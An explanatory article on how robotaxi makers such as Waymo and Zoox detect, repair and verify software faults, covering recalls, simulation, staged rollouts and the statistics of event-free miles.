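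Companies often describe a fix only as a "software update", which could mean a change to a rule, a model or both. A single kind of incident can need several repairs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox traced its cars' needless lane crossings to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and poor attempts to avoid blocking intersections. An update in November 2025 dealt with only some of these problems, so Zoox released another in December.

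### Looking for faults before they cause an incident

A car can be dangerous even when none of its parts is broken. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a design can't handle a situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Unsafe situations that the developers don't know about are the hardest to deal with, and the pole in the Phoenix alley was probably one of them until the crash. The standard is meant to shrink this group. Developers can never prove that it is empty, so they have to show evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

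One way to search is to replay logged drives, which means running new software on old sensor data. This is cheap and uses real scenes, but the recorded traffic can't react. Suppose engineers replay the San Francisco drive in which a Waymo slowed for a flock of birds. If the new software slows sooner, the recorded SUV behind still follows its original path and hits the virtual car, although a real driver might have braked.

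In a simulator, other road users can react to the car, and engineers can alter the scene by moving a pole or closing a gate sooner. Ten values for each of five features give 100,000 versions of the scene. But engineers still have to choose the features, and if every simulated pole stands behind a kerb, even a million scenes won't reveal the Phoenix fault.

Waymo says generative models can produce scenes its cars have never recorded. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera and lidar data. Its examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. Waymo also says a single large model underlies its driving software, its simulator and a "critic" that searches for poor driving. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show how many faults the generated scenes have exposed. About two months after the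 announcement, a Waymo drove into a flooded road, so the ability to simulate floods didn't ensure that the car would stop for one.

On a closed course, staff can put up a real chain and test the car's actual sensors and brakes, but only in a limited number of scenes. When Waymo expands, it runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

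Zoox combined several of these methods after its crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Its software could predict with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep going, when in fact it stopped. Zoox paused all driverless driving. Two days later, after simulations showed that the fault occurred only above 40 miles an hour, it resumed in lower-speed areas. It tested a repair in simulation and on cars with human drivers, then released it on 16 and 17 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). The next month, after an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it, Zoox again paused driverless driving and tested a repair in simulation and on vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

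Companies can also release software to a few cars first. If 100 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 180,000 miles in 12 days. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has a 16% chance of appearing in that time. Once 3,000 cars have the software, the fault appears about every two days. Waymo's school bus fault may have gone unnoticed for this reason. The software was dated 20 August and on much of the fleet by mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September.

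### What a million event-free miles can prove

If a fault occurs at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−r × N). The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−r × N) = 0.05, so r × N = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ N

A million miles without an event therefore can't rule out a rate of three per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles. If Zoox's 105 recalled robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day, they would need about three months to drive the million miles required for even this limited test of the smoke repair.

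| Miles without an event | The fault could still occur as often as once every |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 333,000 miles |
| 15 million | 5 million miles |
| 150 million | 50 million miles |

The evidence that Waymo's fix for poles worked is better. Waymo had one known crash of this type in roughly its first 50 million driverless miles, through the end of 2024, and no known ones in the 150 million or so since. If such crashes still happened once every 50 million miles, the chance of having none in 150 million miles would be about 5%. But a single crash gives only a rough idea of the old rate, and Waymo has changed much else in its software since.

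For many faults, encounters are a better measure than miles. A million miles driven in July, for example, include hardly any encounters with school buses. By the same formula, a company needs about 300 correct stops for school buses to show that its cars fail to stop for fewer than one in a hundred.

### Do new errors appear as fast as old ones disappear?

The optimistic view is that each mistake needs fixing only once, because every car in a robotaxi fleet gets the update. The crash record gives this some support. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). SFist reports that Waymo told CNN the incidents CNN had collected were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

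The Star reported in August 2026 that Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle" as the company expanded. Some experts worry that such problems will get worse as the technology spreads, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis were replacing one set of transport problems with another.

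Both views can be right at once. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which causes one failure per 100 million miles until engineers repair it. A fleet that drives 15 million miles a month starts with 150 failures a month. This is what happens after 100 million miles:

| Repairs | Failures a month, same fleet | Failures a month, fleet three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Every repair works | 55 | 166 |
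| Half of the repairs work | 91 | 273 |

With perfect repairs, the failure rate per mile falls by 63%, but a fleet that has tripled in size has more failures each month than it did at the start. A passenger's risk falls with the rate, but city officials and emergency crews have more failures to deal with.

Expansion also adds new kinds of situations, which the example leaves out. Waymo began its freeway service in 2025, and by April 2026 its cars were driving into freeway construction zones. But expansion doesn't explain every fault, since a software change triggered the one involving school buses.

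The California DMV must now judge how well such fixes carry over to new situations. It will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If those cars handled 300 closures without an error, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a hundred. At that rate, a fleet of thousands would soon make an error.
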